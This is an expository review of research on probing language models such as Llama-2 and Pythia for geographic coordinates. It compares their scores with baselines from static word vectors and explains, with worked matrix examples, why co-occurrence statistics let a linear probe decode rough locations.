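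The minimum of 5,000 page views over three years is fewer than five views a day, so it doesn't restrict the list to famous places. But only views of the English Wikipedia count, so a small railway station in England can pass because local readers look it up, while a sizeable town in central Africa may fail because its inhabitants read about it in French. The effect is visible in Barenholtz's breakdown by continent, which covers the names that have a GloVe vector (one of the standard sets of static word vectors) and includes 9,953 places in the Americas, 9,614 in Europe, 7,104 in Asia, 3,526 in Oceania and 2,406 in Africa. Oceania has more places on the list than Africa, although Africa has about thirty times as many people. Some of that imbalance may come from African names lacking GloVe vectors more often, but this can hardly explain all of it.

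The surplus of British railway stations that Gurnee and Tegmark mention makes a place's type a clue to its location. English Wikipedia typically gives these stations titles such as "Reading railway station". If most names on the list that end in "station" are British, a probe can shift its predictions for all of them towards Britain and usually be right. The embedding of "station" is enough for this, and so is a random vector assigned to the same token. This shortcut depends on the makeup of the list and would fail on a list with as many stations from Japan as from Britain.

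Gurnee and Tegmark's test on withheld types limits how much of Llama-2's accuracy can come from this. They trained the probe without any places of a given type and then tested it on that type. A probe trained without stations, for example, could not have learned that stations are British. The average proximity error rose from 0.120 to 0.151 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 0.113 to 0.147 for the 70-billion one. Both errors are still far better than chance, so the probes kept most of their accuracy. They couldn't run the test on populated places, though, which make up most of the list. They also ran it only on the trained models' activations, so we can't tell from it how much of the layer-0 score of about 0.5 depends on type. A natural next step would be to withhold types from a layer-0 probe, whose score may well fall much further.

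### Frequency as a predictor of location

The frequency of a place name might predict the place's location, if places in some regions are mentioned more often than places elsewhere. It might also affect how accurately a probe locates the place, because the language model learned more about places it encountered often. Only the first possibility provides a control baseline in the sense used here, since a probe can be given a frequency as input and scored on the coordinates it predicts.

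None of the papers discussed here reports a coordinate probe given only frequencies, page views or name lengths. The nearest evidence comes from Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*. They searched 3.5 million documents from the Pile, the text used to train Pythia, for each country's name and found about 15 million matches. Countries further north tended to have higher counts (p = 0.06), and the counts did not correlate with longitude. The paper doesn't give the size of the correlation with latitude, but in a standard two-sided test on 200 to 300 countries and territories, a p-value of 0.06 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.11 to 0.13, which would explain less than 2 per cent of the variance in latitude.

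That concerns countries, however, and the frequencies of individual places could be more informative because of how the list was selected. Name length might be even more useful. The names that Gurnee and Tegmark rewrote for American counties are long, as are those of British railway stations, while many towns elsewhere have one-word names.

Counting exact matches of a name doesn't work well for a frequency-only probe. Godey and colleagues give the example of Fully, a town in Switzerland whose count would include every use of the English word "fully", and they decided against counting place names for this reason. Page views avoid the problem because each article is about one place. They would be a convenient first input, since Gurnee and Tegmark already used them to filter their list. For Pythia, whose training data is public, counts in the training text could be added if a disambiguation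 tool first separated the places from other uses of the same words. The remaining inputs would be the numbers of characters, words and tokens in the name.

A linear regression on the logarithm of page views can only move its prediction along one straight line across the map as views increase, so it would miss a pattern in which the most viewed places are in Europe, the least viewed in Australia and those in between in the United States. Dividing each measure into perhaps twenty bands, and giving the probe a separate yes/no input for each band, would let it find any such pattern with fewer than a hundred inputs.

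Such a probe will probably score low, since every continent has both famous and obscure places. A score of 0.05 would rule out frequency as a serious explanation of the published results. If the probe scored 0.3, however, the mix of places in the list would be inflating every probe's accuracy, because both the language models and the static word vectors probably encode some information about how common a name is.

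### Frequency as a condition on accuracy

There is much better evidence that language models locate frequently mentioned places more accurately. Godey and colleagues fitted coordinate probes to many models, including GPT-2, BERT, Pythia and Llama-2, using Gurnee and Tegmark's list and the question "Where is X in the world?" Even very small models produced recognisable maps, and R² rose steadily with model size within each family. For the Pythia models, they then compared the squared error on each place with several possible causes. The error tended to be lower for places in countries whose names occur often in the Pile, but the correlation was mild, and it wasn't statistically significant for the smallest model. A place's own population did not correlate with the error.

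Part of this effect may come from the probe rather than the language model. Countries that English text mentions often probably also have more places on a list drawn from English Wikipedia. The probe would then train on more examples from those countries and do better on them, even if the language model had learned about all countries equally well. Training the probe on the same number of places from each country would separate the two explanations.

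As the Pythia models grew, the error fell on every continent, but the Gini coefficient of the errors, a measure of inequality usually applied to incomes, went up. Both can happen because the Gini coefficient measures relative differences. If the errors for two countries fall from 10 and 30 to 4 and 20, the gap narrows, but the second country's error goes from three times the first's to five times. Godey and colleagues conclude that scale can amplify geographic bias, which is fair if bias means relative differences in error.

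They also checked whether larger models score better only because their activations have more dimensions. They joined each activation to a copy of itself, which doubled the number of dimensions, and found slightly lower scores. This is a weak control because a linear probe on two copies can make only the same predictions as a probe on one. The copy changes only the effect of the ridge penalty. Barenholtz's reduction to 300 components tests this concern better.

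How often a name occurs may matter less than how often it occurs with a related name. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied factual relations such as the one between a country and its largest city. For each relation, they used eight examples to build a linear map from the model's internal vector for the subject (the country) to its vector for the answer (the city). They tested the map by using it to edit the subject's vector and counting how often the model switched to the intended new answer. Across relations, this success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often the subject and answer occur together in the training text, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the answer alone.

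The success rate averaged over 90 per cent once a relation's subjects and answers occurred together often enough. The threshold was about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B and 4,000 for OLMo-1B, two open models trained on the same text, and about 2,000 for GPT-J, an older model. For the OLMo models, which have saved versions from different points in training, it made no difference when in training a relation reached the threshold.

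The relations did not include coordinates, and the correlations describe whole relations rather than single places, so the thresholds don't transfer directly. Merullo and colleagues also dropped the relation between landmarks and continents, because the answer was Antarctica in 74 per cent of cases. Still, their result suggests that how often "Adair County" occurs near "Iowa" would predict a probe's error better than how often it occurs at all. A fair comparison between a language model and a baseline could group the test places by this count of shared occurrences and report both scores for each group.

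Barenholtz's split between places with and without an entity vector is the only published comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's list that comes close to this. He trained each probe on all the training places, then scored the two groups separately.

| Source of the vectors | With an entity vector (5,995 places) | Without (695 places) |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, name average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.34 / 0.28 |
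| fastText, name average | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.59 / 0.57 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.70 / 0.71 |

Having an entity vector is only a rough measure of how well known a place is. The vectors come from a copy of Wikipedia made in April 2018, and Barenholtz matched places to articles by name. A well-known place may lack a vector because its article has a different title, and an obscure one may have a vector because someone had written its article by then. All the places passed the page-view filter, so the split doesn't cover unknown ones. Since R² depends on how widely the places in a group are spread, some of the drop may come from a narrower spread among the 695 places rather than from larger errors.

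Even so, the drop is useful because it affects all the sources. Among places with an entity vector, Llama-2-7B leads GloVe by 0.41 for latitude and 0.35 for longitude, an average of 0.38. Among places without one, it leads by 0.36 and 0.43, an average of about 0.40. If Llama-2's lead came mainly from having more information about famous places, it should have been clearly smaller in the second group.

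## Word co-occurrence as a rival predictor of location

Llama-2's token embeddings come from training a language model. Co-occurrence methods don't need one because they start from counts of which words appear near each other.

### From counts to vectors

The simplest co-occurrence method is a table of raw counts, with a row and a column for every word. Each entry records how often two words appear within a fixed distance of each other, in either order. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026), for example, reduces the English Wikipedia of November 2023 to its nouns and counts pairs up to 16 positions apart. It weights a pair at distance *d* by 16/*d*, so adjacent words count 16 times as much as words 16 positions apart. A probe can take the rows of such a table as input. According to Godey and colleagues, Louwerse and Benesh showed in 2012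 that the co-occurrence table of *The Lord of the Rings* was enough to predict the coordinates of places in Middle-earth.

Raw counts mostly reflect how common the words are. Suppose a text yields ten billion pairs, of which 5,000 join "Lisbon" with "the" and only 500 join "Lisbon" with "Portugal". An association score corrects for this by comparing the observed frequency of a pair with the frequency expected by chance. Karkada and colleagues write $P_{ij}$ for the probability that words *i* and *j* share a window, and $P_i = \sum_j P_{ij}$ for the overall probability of word *i*. In this notation the best-known association score, pointwise mutual information, is

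$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_i P_j}$$

If "Lisbon" is one word in 100,000, "Portugal" one in 20,000 and "the" one in 20, we would expect 5,000 pairs of "Lisbon" and "the" by chance, but only 5 of "Lisbon" and "Portugal". The score is therefore 0 for "the" and log 100, or about 4.6, for "Portugal".

A co-occurrence table has a column for every word in the vocabulary. Static word vectors compress it to a few hundred numbers per word. GloVe fits its vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors approximates the logarithm of their co-occurrence count. Word2Vec adjusts its vectors while passing through the text, without building the table, until words and their neighbours predict each other well. fastText works like Word2Vec, but in its usual form it also learns vectors for the letter sequences inside words, so some of its accuracy may come from spelling. The compressed vectors still encode relations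 between places. Ruder's *Do LMs Represent Space and Time?* cites the classic example, in which the vector for Paris, minus France, plus Italy, is nearest to the vector for Rome.

The name average is the mean of the word vectors for a name, leaving out any words that have no vector. Like the average of a language model's token embeddings, it loses the order of the words and how they combine.

An entity vector avoids the averaging. Wikipedia2Vec, the tool that Barenholtz used, treats each Wikipedia article as an extra item in the vocabulary, so Portland, Oregon, and Portland, Maine, get separate vectors. When a page links to the article on Portland, Oregon, the words around the link help train that city's vector. The pattern of links between articles also contributes, so an entity vector reflects editors' decisions about which articles to connect as well as word co-occurrence.

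### Word2Vec against BERT and GPT-2

Liétard and colleagues had already compared word vectors with language models on their 3,527 cities. For the language models, they put each city's name into three short sentences, such as "He lives in X", and averaged the activations over the last four layers and over the name's tokens. The word vectors were 300-dimensional Word2Vec vectors trained on Google News. The researchers fitted the probes to 80 per cent of the cities and measured the average error in kilometres on the rest.

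| Source of the vectors | Linear probe | Small neural network as probe |
|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT | 3,780 | 4,195 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa | 4,148 | 4,278 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |

With the linear probe, only BERT-large beats Word2Vec. Word2Vec has the lowest error with the neural network, 700 kilometres below the next best source. Only Word2Vec improves with this more flexible probe, so a linear probe may understate how much location information word vectors contain. This evidence is limited because Liétard and colleagues did not tune the linear probe's penalty, and a badly chosen penalty could hurt some sources more than others.

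Results for 249 countries and territories were similar. Word2Vec had the lowest error with the linear probe (4,379 kilometres), and BERT-large had the lowest with the neural network. At predicting whether two countries share a border, Word2Vec was 84.9 per cent accurate, compared with 80.8 per cent for GPT-2 and 87.3 per cent for BERT-large. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the language models did not do significantly better than Word2Vec.

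Gurnee and Tegmark attribute Liétard and colleagues' result to model size. The largest model in that study had 345 million parameters, which Gurnee and Tegmark describe as 500 times smaller than Llama-2-70B, though the ratio is closer to 200. Their objection has held up fairly well, since Godey and colleagues later found that accuracy rises steadily with model size.

The language models had other disadvantages besides their size. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activation at "Los" cannot reflect the "Angeles" that follows. Averaging over a name's tokens includes these incomplete activations, which may be part of the reason GPT-2 came last. BERT avoids this problem because it processes the whole sentence at once. The word vectors were also trained on far more text. By Liétard and colleagues' figures, Word2Vec learned from 150 billion words, about 45 times as many as BERT's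 3.3 billion.

In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) tested larger models on the same list of cities. They had the models complete sentences such as "The latitude and longitude of Kathmandu are", without training a probe. In the best case, the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama-2, had an average error of 386 kilometres, which they present as an 85 per cent reduction from Word2Vec's 2,612 kilometres.

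However, LLaMA gave usable coordinates for only 31 per cent of the cities in that test. When the same question came after three worked examples, it answered for 99 per cent, and its average error rose to 1,634 kilometres. Bhandari and colleagues suspect that without examples the model tends not to answer for cities whose coordinates were missing from its training text. The 85 per cent figure comes from comparing LLaMA on the cities it answered for with Word2Vec on a random fifth of the list. LLaMA's average error is still lower than Word2Vec's when it answers for nearly all the cities, but by a smaller margin.

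The same experiment shows that having many parameters does not by itself make a model accurate. OPT, another Meta model with 13 billion parameters, missed by 6,052 or 6,830 kilometres when given examples, depending on the wording of the prompt. That is little better than the error of about 6,900 kilometres that Liétard and colleagues' linear probes had with shuffled coordinates.

### Static vectors on the released places

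Barenholtz ran the comparison that Gurnee and Tegmark had left out. He used their released list of places, their train-test split and the same kind of ridge regression, but replaced the activations with 300-dimensional name averages. The Llama-2-7B score in the table is the one Gurnee and Tegmark reported.

| Source of the vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | R², average | Names covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
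| GloVe | 0.469 | 0.526 | 0.497 | 85% |
| Word2Vec | 0.547 | 0.573 | 0.560 | 88% |
| fastText | 0.586 | 0.594 | 0.590 | 92% |
| Llama-2-7B | not given | not given | 0.881 | all |

The word vectors score well above zero, and about as well as the average of Llama-2-7B's own token embeddings. More than half of Llama-2's score of 0.881 is therefore not evidence of anything beyond word statistics.

R² understates the gap between the word vectors and Llama-2. The word vectors' R² of 0.590 is two-thirds of Llama-2-7B's 0.881, but their typical (root mean square) error is 64 per cent of the standard deviation, nearly twice Llama-2-7B's 34 per cent. Median errors differ even more. When Barenholtz split the places at random into five parts and predicted each part from the other four, the median errors were 12 degrees of latitude and 34 of longitude for GloVe, and 3 and 8 degrees for Llama-2-7B. At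 the latitude of Lyon or Minneapolis, 34 degrees of longitude is about 2,700 kilometres and 8 degrees is about 630.

The last column of the table matters because each score covers only the places that have a vector. Barenholtz generously counts a name as covered if at least one of its words has a vector. If GloVe has no vector for "Vršovice", "Vršovice railway station" still counts as covered, but its average includes only "railway" and "station", and the probe will probably place it in Britain rather than Prague.

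The GloVe and fastText scores exclude names with no known words, whereas Llama-2 produces an activation for every name, however obscure. If the missing places were spread over the world like the others, guessing the mean coordinates for them would lower GloVe's score from 0.497 to about 0.85 × 0.497 = 0.42, and fastText's from 0.590 to 0.54.

On the 6,690 test places that GloVe covers, Llama-2-7B scores 0.88 for both latitude and longitude, while GloVe scores 0.47 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The excess accuracy is 0.41 for latitude and 0.35 for longitude, close to the difference between the separately published scores. Coverage makes little difference here because GloVe misses only 15 per cent of the names, but it can matter a lot when a list is small and selected by hand.

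### The change of sample between versions

The scores of static word vectors depend on which places are tested. They reach R² values of 0.50 to 0.59 on the released places, but the earlier version of Barenholtz's paper, from March 2026, reported 0.66 to 0.87 for the same kinds of vector on 100 hand-picked cities. Comparing the upper end of that range with Llama-2's 0.88 to 0.91 on the world list would suggest that language models add almost nothing.

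Chance probably doesn't account for the drop. By the usual large-sample formula, an R² of about 0.7 measured on 100 places has a standard error of roughly 0.05. Training set size doesn't explain it either, because fewer examples normally make a probe worse, and scores were higher on the small list. The cities themselves must have been much easier. A well-known city's name is likely to occur often in text, frequently near the name of its country, so its word vector is good. The released list is full of counties, railway stations and lakes whose names consist mostly of general words. Barenholtz acknowledged in the earlier version that filtering the cities for vocabulary coverage might favour easy cases, and that his sample did not match Gurnee and Tegmark's.

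The current version, dated 6 October 2026, drops the city lists. Barenholtz says in it that he removed an analysis of 272 cities and that every regression now includes an intercept, a constant added to each prediction. He has published his code, but there appears to be no independent replication or published reply yet.

The small lists also weaken a negative result from the earlier version. Barenholtz found that the same vectors did not predict a city's elevation, population or GDP per person. This is a useful check that a probe cannot extract every property from word vectors, but he conceded that with so few cities, a low score does not show that the information is absent.

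### Vectors for places already identified

Barenholtz found an entity vector for 89 per cent of the places and scored all the sources on the 5,984 test places they have in common.

| Source of the vectors | R² | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Entity vector (Wikipedia2Vec) | 0.79 for both coordinates | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.79 on average | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 latitude, 0.90 longitude | 758 km |

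On nearly the same places, GloVe's name average scores 0.48 and 0.55. Replacing it with an entity vector closes about 70 per cent of the gap to Llama-2-7B and brings the score level with Pythia-2.8B. This is Barenholtz's strongest result for places. A fixed list of 300 numbers per place, with no processing of the name, can produce an R² that many readers would have taken as evidence of a map.

The entity vectors compare much less favourably on median error than on R². Their median error is over three times Llama-2-7B's and twice Pythia's. If a minority of very large errors lowers Pythia's R² to the entity vectors' level, confusion between places could be the cause. Pythia receives only the name, so if it confuses one Georgia or one Santiago with another, the prediction lands on the wrong continent. Entity vectors avoid this confusion because each is assigned to a specific place in advance,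 but their predictions are imprecise nearly everywhere.

One could easily test this explanation by rescoring both sources on places whose names have only one plausible referent. If confusion between places causes Pythia's worst errors, its R² on those places should rise well above that of the entity vectors. Barenholtz doesn't report this comparison.

The comparison may unfairly favor entity vectors. Besides starting from a known place, they are trained on Wikipedia, which is also the source of Gurnee and Tegmark's list. Every place on that list has an article with enough readers to pass their filter, and articles about places tend to name the surrounding region in the first sentence, which makes them especially useful training material for this test.

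Barenholtz accepts both points. He writes that the entity baseline is not a fair competitor to the transformer and calls it "an existence proof". He thinks it shows that once the right place is given, fixed associations are enough to reproduce most of the probe's performance.

The reply is reasonable because it shows that an R² of 0.79 doesn't require anything richer than associations, though Pythia may still reach that score in another way. The Wikipedia part of the objection is less serious than it looks, since Pythia's training text also includes English Wikipedia, though only as a small share.

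The hyperlinks are a bigger problem for the claim that word associations suffice. A link from a village's article to its district's article gives Wikipedia2Vec a clearer signal that the two places belong together than plain text does. If the links contribute much of the accuracy, the result depends on the encyclopedia's structure as well as on word associations. Retraining the entity vectors without the link structure would show how much the links contribute.

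### Which words carry the signal

Barenholtz also examined which kinds of words the GloVe probe relies on. In the earlier version, he looked for words whose closeness to a city's name tracks the city's climate. Names closer to "dengue" and "tropical" tended to belong to warmer cities, and names closer to "skiing" and "chemist" to colder ones. This suggests that word vectors carry location because people write about different things in different places.

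Correlations like these do not show that the probe needs the words in question. For that, Barenholtz removed whole categories of words from the vectors. To remove country names, he took the GloVe vectors of 68 of them and found the main directions along which they vary, up to a maximum of 20. If the columns of *U* are those directions, each place's vector *v* becomes

$$v' = v - UU^{\top}v$$

The new vector has no component along any of the directions. The place names do not change. He then fitted a new probe to the altered vectors and recorded how far R² fell.

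Removing any 20 directions can hurt a probe, so the drop needs a baseline. In the current version, Barenholtz built 200 random sets of words for each category, matched to it in number of words, frequency, capitalisation and vector length, and removed the same number of directions for each set. The figures in brackets are the average drops for these matched sets.

| Category removed | Drop in R², latitude | Drop in R², longitude |
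|---|---|---|
| Country names | 0.095 (0.032) | 0.091 (0.055) |
| Regions and continents | 0.053 (0.022) | 0.037 (0.032) |
| Climate and weather | 0.019 (0.008) | 0.004 (0.008) |
| Culture and language | 0.019 (0.020) | 0.017 (0.029) |
| Cardinal directions | 0.013 (0.007) | 0.005 (0.013) |
| Economic terms | 0.008 (0.008) | 0.006 (0.009) |

Country names matter most. They are the only category whose removal worsens predictions of both latitude and longitude significantly more than removing matched sets of random words. Removing region or climate words does so only for latitude, which makes sense because climate changes far more from north to south than from east to west. Removing any of the other categories worsens predictions no more than removing random words.

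Matching the random sets improves on the earlier version, in which Barenholtz compared the drops with those from removing unmatched random directions. Twenty random directions out of 300 hold about 7 per cent of the variance on average, but the 20 directions for country names hold 17 per cent of the variance in the place vectors. Removing the country-name directions therefore removes more information overall, including information unrelated to countries.

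The effect was also smaller on the released places. In the earlier version, removing country names cut the latitude score by 0.41, from 0.71. On the released places, it cut the score by 0.095, from 0.47. Removing all six categories at once had lowered the earlier score to 0.27, which looked like good evidence that a few kinds of words carry most of the signal. Barenholtz now concludes that the signal is not confined to these directions. The larger training set probably explains part of the change. With tens of thousands of examples, a new probe can find and use other directions that vary with location, such as those for French surnames or American sports.

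For the same reason, a small drop doesn't mean that country information, which could be present many times over, is unimportant to the probe. The test also leaves state names unchanged, and these are sometimes part of the place's name, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A direct measurement is needed to determine how much of the accuracy comes from getting the country right.

### Differences in text, training and size

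Barenholtz's comparison cannot separate the effects of several differences between Llama-2-7B and GloVe, the most obvious of which is the amount of training text. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that this amount explains why probes do better on Llama-2 than on Pythia, since Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. They found a striking gap even though the largest Pythia model they probed had 6.9 billion parameters, almost as many as the smallest Llama-2. If more training text can improve probe results for a transformer, it might also improve them for word vectors.

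The published scores suggest that the amount of training text only partly explains how well location can be predicted. If Barenholtz's Word2Vec vectors are the standard Google News ones, they were trained on about half as much text as Pythia, by Liétard and colleagues' count. Yet Word2Vec has an R² of 0.56 and Pythia-2.8B about 0.78, though the two sets of places differ slightly. The entity vectors match Pythia's R² after training on Wikipedia alone, which Liétard and colleagues put at 2.5 billion words when BERT was trained. A modest amount of text about the right places seems to help as much as a much larger amount of general text.

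The languages and topics covered in the training text may matter too. Godey and colleagues found that XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, did worse than comparable models, even though its training text presumably described more of the world. They also found that BERT-large matched Pythia-1B, which has three times as many parameters.

The best way to deal with this confound would be to train GloVe or Word2Vec on the Pile, Pythia's own training text, and compare its accuracy with Pythia's on the same places. Any remaining gap in accuracy could not come from a difference in training text. Much of the gap would probably remain, because Pythia models of all sizes learned from the same text and the larger ones are more accurate.

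The training objective is harder to equalise. GloVe is trained only to reproduce how often pairs of words occur together, while a language model is trained to predict the next token from everything before it. Bhandari and colleagues had LLaMA-13B continue phrases such as "Albany is near" and "Albany and" for 93 American cities. After "near" the model produced places close to the city, after "far from" it produced more distant ones, and after "and" its answers were spread across the map. In a table of co-occurrence counts, all three phrases add to the same entry. LLaMA has evidently learned something about distance that these counts leave out, although the experiment doesn't show that this knowledge helps a coordinate probe.

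Some of the gap may come from averaging word vectors rather than from the training objective. The Google News vectors cover many phrases, including the names of large cities, so "New York" can have its own vector. Using these phrase vectors where they exist would provide a baseline between the name average and the entity vector. This baseline would treat each name as a unit, but it would not distinguish between places that share a name or use Wikipedia's links. Barenholtz averages the vectors of the separate words and expects this to understate what word associations can provide.

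Finally, Barenholtz tested no model larger than Llama-2-7B, and he notes that the strongest claims concern much larger ones. Gurnee and Tegmark's scores for the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, 0.896 and 0.911, exceed fastText's by a little over 0.3, but the scores come from different sets of places. R² is a poor measure for comparing larger models, because a model that already scores 0.911 can gain at most 0.089. If larger models represent locations more precisely, the improvement should be easier to see in the median error, which fell from 1,192 kilometres for Pythia-2.8B to 758 for Llama-2-7B while R² rose by only a tenth.

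## Why co-occurrence statistics allow coordinates to be decoded

Karkada and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) offer a mathematical explanation of why a linear probe can decode rough coordinates from GloVe and Word2Vec vectors. If places are mentioned together more often the closer they are to each other, the vectors that best summarise the co-occurrence counts contain something like a map.

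### The normalised co-occurrence matrix

Karkada and colleagues counted word pairs in the English Wikipedia up to 16 words apart, with more weight on closer pairs. The normalised matrix $M^\star$ compares each pair's co-occurrence probability $P_{ij}$ with $P_iP_j$, the probability expected by chance:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\frac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

A pair that occurs as often as chance predicts has an $M^\star$ entry of 0. A pair that occurs twice as often has an entry of 0.67, close to its pointwise mutual information of log 2, or 0.69. The two measures diverge for strong associations. "Lisbon" and "Portugal", whose pointwise mutual information was 4.6 in the earlier example, would have an entry of only 1.96. Entries always lie between −2 and 2, so a few extreme pairs can't dominate the fit, which makes the matrix easier to approximate.

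With a vocabulary of 25,000 words, $M^\star$ has 625 million entries. A word-embedding model compresses it by giving each word *d* numbers, chosen so that the dot product of two words' vectors comes close to their entry in the matrix. The best choice uses the eigenvectors of $M^\star$. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, that the matrix merely rescales when it multiplies the list, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. If $\phi_{i\mu}$ is word *i*'s entry in eigenvector *μ*, and $\lambda_\mu$ is the eigenvalue, the word's vector has the entries

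$$w_{i\mu} = \phi_{i\mu}\sqrt{|\lambda_\mu|}$$

for the *d* largest eigenvalues. An earlier paper by Karkada and others showed that training Word2Vec comes close to solving this problem. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) applied the same approach to discrete attributes, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Geography needs a continuous version.

### Five towns on a line

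The key assumption is that the association between two places depends only on the distance between them:

$$P_{ij} = P_iP_j\,\tilde{C}(\text{distance between } i \text{ and } j)$$

Every entry of $M^\star$ for a pair of places then also depends only on the distance between them. Two towns 100 kilometres apart in France should have the same association as two towns 100 kilometres apart in Japan. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry, because moving both places by the same amount leaves their association unchanged.

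Take five towns spaced one unit apart on a straight road, and let the association between two towns be $e^{-\text{distance}}$. Neighbours have an association of 0.368, and towns two, three and four units apart have 0.135, 0.050 and 0.018. The matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.368 & 0.135 & 0.050 & 0.018 \\ 0.368 & 1 & 0.368 & 0.135 & 0.050 \\ 0.135 & 0.368 & 1 & 0.368 & 0.135 \\ 0.050 & 0.135 & 0.368 & 1 & 0.368 \\ 0.018 & 0.050 & 0.135 & 0.368 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

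Its largest component is about (0.63, 0.90, 1, 0.90, 0.63), which only reflects how central each town is. Centring removes most of this pattern by subtracting the mean of the five town vectors from each one, so the remaining components describe differences between towns. In the matrix, this means subtracting each row's mean and each column's mean and adding back the overall mean.

Because the road looks the same from both ends, the components are either symmetric about the middle town or reverse sign there. A component that reverses sign has the form (*a*, *b*, 0, −*b*, −*a*). Its entries add up to zero, so centring doesn't change it. Multiplying by the first two rows of the matrix gives

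$$(1 - 0.018)a + (0.368 - 0.050)b = \lambda a$$
$$(0.368 - 0.050)a + (1 - 0.135)b = \lambda b$$

Setting *a* = 1 and eliminating λ leaves $b^2 + 0.368b - 1 = 0$, so *b* is 0.833 or −1.201. The corresponding eigenvalues are 1.247 and 0.600. The symmetric components have eigenvalues of 0.861 and 0.495 after centring, so the leading component is

$$(1,\ 0.83,\ 0,\ -0.83,\ -1)$$

The towns' positions, measured from the middle one, are (2, 1, 0, −1, −2). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives 5.67. Dividing this by both lists' lengths, √10 and √3.39, gives a correlation of 0.97. The leading component puts the towns in the right order and nearly the right places, even though it was computed without using their positions.

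A linear probe given only this component does best by multiplying it by 1.67, which gives (1.67, 1.39, 0, −1.39, −1.67) and an R² of 0.95. This places the end towns too close to the middle. The component with the next largest eigenvalue, about (0.75, −0.25, −1, −0.25, 0.75), can't correct this because it has the same value at both ends. Adding 0.33 times the component (1, −1.20, 0, 1.20, −1) to 1.67 times the leading one gives the positions exactly. Because there are only five towns and all of them were used to fit the probe, this example shows what information the vectors contain but doesn't measure accuracy on held-out places.

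### Why the components are waves

The entries of the leading component lie on a sine wave that completes a little over half a cycle along the road, and those of the component with −1.20 lie on a faster wave. Multiplying a pattern by the matrix replaces each town's value with a weighted sum over all the towns, with most of the weight on nearby ones. These sums are larger in magnitude overall for a slow wave, because neighbouring towns have similar values, than for a fast wave, where positive and negative values largely cancel. Slow waves therefore have the larger eigenvalues and take up the first dimensions of the word vectors.

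Karkada and colleagues prove this for regularly spaced items. If associations decay exponentially along a long, densely filled line, a wave's eigenvalue is proportional to

$$\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}$$

where *k* is its frequency and *σ* is the distance over which associations decay. A higher frequency always means a smaller eigenvalue. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* describes the consequence for the size of an embedding, which is that each extra dimension brings in a finer pattern of co-occurrence.

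A probe's job is to rebuild a straight line, the coordinate itself, from these waves. On a line from −1 to 1 whose ends are joined, like a calendar, the standard formula is

$$x = \frac{2}{\pi}\left(\sin \pi x - \tfrac{1}{2}\sin 2\pi x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3\pi x - \dots\right)$$

The first wave explains 61 per cent of the variance in *x*, the second adds 15 per cent and the third about 7. The total rises more slowly than for the five towns because the coordinate jumps from 1 to −1 where the ends meet, and smooth waves reproduce a jump poorly.

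Proposition 4 in the paper turns this into a guarantee for regular grids with joined edges. If the vectors contain the *r* slowest waves, the best linear probe leaves unexplained a share of the variance no larger than

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(\left(\frac{r}{V_D}\right)^{1/D} - \frac{\sqrt{D}}{2}\right)^{-1}$$

Here *D* is the number of coordinates, and $V_D$ is 2 for a line and π for a map. On a line, doubling the number of components roughly halves this limit. On a map, the same reduction takes four times as many components. With 100 components, at most 12 per cent is left unexplained, and with 400, at most 6 per cent. A map needs more components because its waves can run in any direction, and only those running along the latitude or longitude axis help the probe.

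By this formula, 300 components should be enough for an R² of at least 0.93, but the 300-dimensional name averages in Barenholtz's comparison reached only 0.50 to 0.59. The formula assumes that every component describes location, whereas real word vectors need most of their dimensions for grammar, topic and other differences between words. It also assumes that the probe is fitted to all the places, with none held out for testing, and that each place has its own vector rather than an average of the vectors for the words in its name.

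### Months and years fit the assumption better than places

The theory's best support comes from words for months and years. Karkada and colleagues measured $M^\star$ for every pair of months in Wikipedia and plotted it against the interval between them. The values fall off exponentially, as the theory requires, and vary little between pairs with the same interval. The only clear misfit is a month's association with itself, which does not affect the order of the components. The values for years also fit an exponential after a constant is subtracted. The formulas then predict the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves in the word vectors, but usually not their absolute sizes.

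The exceptions for time have identifiable causes. The curve of the years has kinks at the two World Wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss the wars that the co-occurrence statistics for those years differ from those for other years. "May" is out of place among the months because it is also a verb.

Karkada and colleagues also tested the decoding result on years. They took the vectors for the years from 1900 to 2020, trained probes on 60 of them at a time, and found that the training error fell with the number of components at the predicted rate. They report no equivalent test for coordinates.

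For geography, they used the 48 contiguous states of the United States. The states are not on a regular grid, so no formula gives their components. Instead, they built a theoretical matrix in which the association between two states is

$$10\,e^{-d/20}$$

with *d* the approximate distance between the states' centres in degrees, and calculated its components numerically. They then drew each component as a map and compared it with maps of the leading components from three kinds of vector: word embeddings computed from Wikipedia, the output of EmbeddingGemma, a model that produces one vector for a whole text, and activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In each case, the leading components vary slowly across the country, and they look much alike.

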